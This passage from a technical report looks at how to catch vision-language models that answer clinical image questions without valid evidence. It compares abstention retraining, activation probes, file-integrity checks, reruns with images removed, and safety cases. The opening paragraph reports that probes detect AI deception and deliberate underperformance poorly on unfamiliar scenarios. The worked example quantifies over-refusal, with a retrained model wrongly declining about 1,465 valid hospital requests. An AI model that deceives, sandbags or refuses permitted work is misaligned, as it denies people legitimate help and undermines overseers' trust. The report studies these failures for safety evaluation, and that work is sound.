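Even a probe with a reasonable AUROC may be of little use when false alarms must be rare. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested probes for deception on unfamiliar scenarios and got AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the probes caught only about 2 to 8 percent of deceptive responses. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) kept only selected directions in the activations. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 for lies about insider trading, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 for deliberate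 underperformance.

### An example with 10,000 requests

Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 requests to a vision-language model and 100 of them lack valid evidence. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, either in its original form or retrained with TIDE, Ahmed and colleagues' method for training a model to decline when the image is blank or wrong. The table uses the rates they measured, averaged over four training runs for the retrained model, and assumes all 100 invalid requests are of the same kind.

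| Kind of invalid input | Slip through, original model | Slip through, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 74 | 0.4 |
| Unrelated real | 24 | 3.5 |
| Same-domain wrong | 38 | 24 |

Retraining almost eliminates errors on blank images, but about two-thirds of the same-domain errors remain. The retrained model also wrongly refuses 14.8 percent of the 9,900 valid requests (about 1,465), up from 2.6 percent (about 257) for the original model.

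If all the invalid images are blank, the retrained model refuses about 1,565 requests, and 15 in 16 of those requests are valid. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each refusal needs about 52 hours to check them all. After finding that nearly all the refusals are mistakes, the reviewer may start to overrule them by habit, including the correct ones.

By contrast, the accepted requests contain few errors, about 24 in roughly 8,460 answers if every invalid image is a wrong image from the same domain. A reviewer who checks answers at random and can recognize a wrong image has to read about 350, on average, to find one error.

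These numbers depend heavily on the training run. False abstention ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 percent across four runs that differed only in their random seed, so the model could refuse anywhere from about 350 to 2,475 of the hospital's valid requests. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstention. The estimate of how many mirages slip through may also be too high, because the image-aware judge used to measure these rates tends to overcount them.

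Adding a detector to the original model does not avoid the trade-off. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues used a probe on the model's activations to block unsupported answers. Only 5.4 percent of invalid inputs still led to mirages, but the false abstention rate was 38.2 percent. With SigLIP, a separate image-text matching network, the rates were 6.0 percent and 25.8 percent, so access to the activations gave no clear advantage here.

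### Checking that the right input arrived

Software outside the model can confirm that a file opened, that it contains more than a uniform color, and that its patient number and examination date match the request. These checks are the only measure discussed here that can catch another patient's X-ray when nothing in the picture identifies the patient. They also prevent the silent failure that Asadi and colleagues describe, in which an upload fails and the model describes an image it never received.

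The main requirement is engineering and staff time. Every program that handles the image has to keep the image's identifier attached, and someone has to resolve mismatches, including those caused by typing errors.

The check relies on the record, so it fails if a technician labels the X-ray with the wrong name. It can also miss faults in the content. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a program that reads temperatures as Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. The value arrives on time from the right sensor but is still wrong. In Sethi and colleagues' tests of tool failures, many errors likewise occurred when a tool reported success but returned unusable content. A check should therefore examine the content as well as the status.

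### Rerunning with the evidence removed or swapped

Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image. If removing the images hardly changes the answers to a type of question, the model is probably not relying on the images for those questions.

One unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model ignores its input, however. Suppose 10 percent of X-rays show a fracture and a model reads every X-ray perfectly. If a tester swaps one X-ray for another at random, the correct answer changes only when exactly one of the two shows a fracture, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, of cases, so even this model will usually give the same answer. Over 200 swaps, it should change about 36 answers, while a model that ignores X-rays should change none. The tester should also repeat some requests unchanged, because many models vary their answers at random.

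A changed answer can also be hard to interpret. Ben-Levi and colleagues point out that the model might have used the image, or the presence of an image might merely have led it to make up a different answer.

Rerunning a model without its input can show whether the model uses that input, but not whether the input is the right one. The main case this test misses is an X-ray from the wrong patient. A model that bases its answer on that X-ray will change its answer when the X-ray is removed, so it passes the test.

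Rerunning every request once roughly doubles the computation. A hospital could instead rerun one request in a hundred, using about 1 percent more computation, to find types of question for which the model ignores images. It would then miss most individual failures.

### Reporting results by kind of input

The retrained model's mirage rate averaged 9.4 percent across three kinds of input: 0.4 percent on blank images, 3.5 percent on unrelated images and 24.4 percent on wrong images from the same domain. A hospital whose main problem is misfiled X-rays should plan for the last figure. The rate also depends on which inputs are counted. In an earlier experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, the same 888 mirages amounted to 75.9 percent of the invalid inputs but 56.9 percent of all inputs.

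Reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of input requires a large enough test of each kind. When a test of $n$ inputs produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95 percent confidence level. After a clean result on 140 blank images, the true rate could still be about 2 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 images with no failures. Same-domain images take the most work to test, because people have to check that each wrong image fails to support the question, and they often disagree about the responses.

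A table of results covers only the kinds of meaningless input that its makers thought to include. It also does not show how often each kind occurs in use. A hospital has to learn that from its own records of failed uploads and misfiled images.

### Requirements in a safety case

Developers of systems that could injure people often write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. As Hodge and colleagues describe it, the case specifies an operational design domain, the conditions under which the safety claims hold. It also sets requirements for each component, and independent testers verify that these are met before deployment. After deployment, a monitor checks for signs that the system has left its domain, and a written plan states how to respond to an alert.

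This process can make the measures above mandatory. A requirement could set separate limits for blank, unrelated and same-domain wrong images, along with a limit on false abstention. It could also require retesting the threshold after every model update, which would have caught the failures Shire and Kim measured. Certified detectors can supply only part of the evidence, because their guarantees cover small changes to particular invalid images.

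Building the safety case is slow and often expensive, and the developer has to keep it up to date for as long as the system is in use. If the case defines the domain only by what inputs look like, the monitor will not flag a chest X-ray from the wrong patient, because it looks like any other chest X-ray. The case has to require separately that each image belongs to the patient named in the request.
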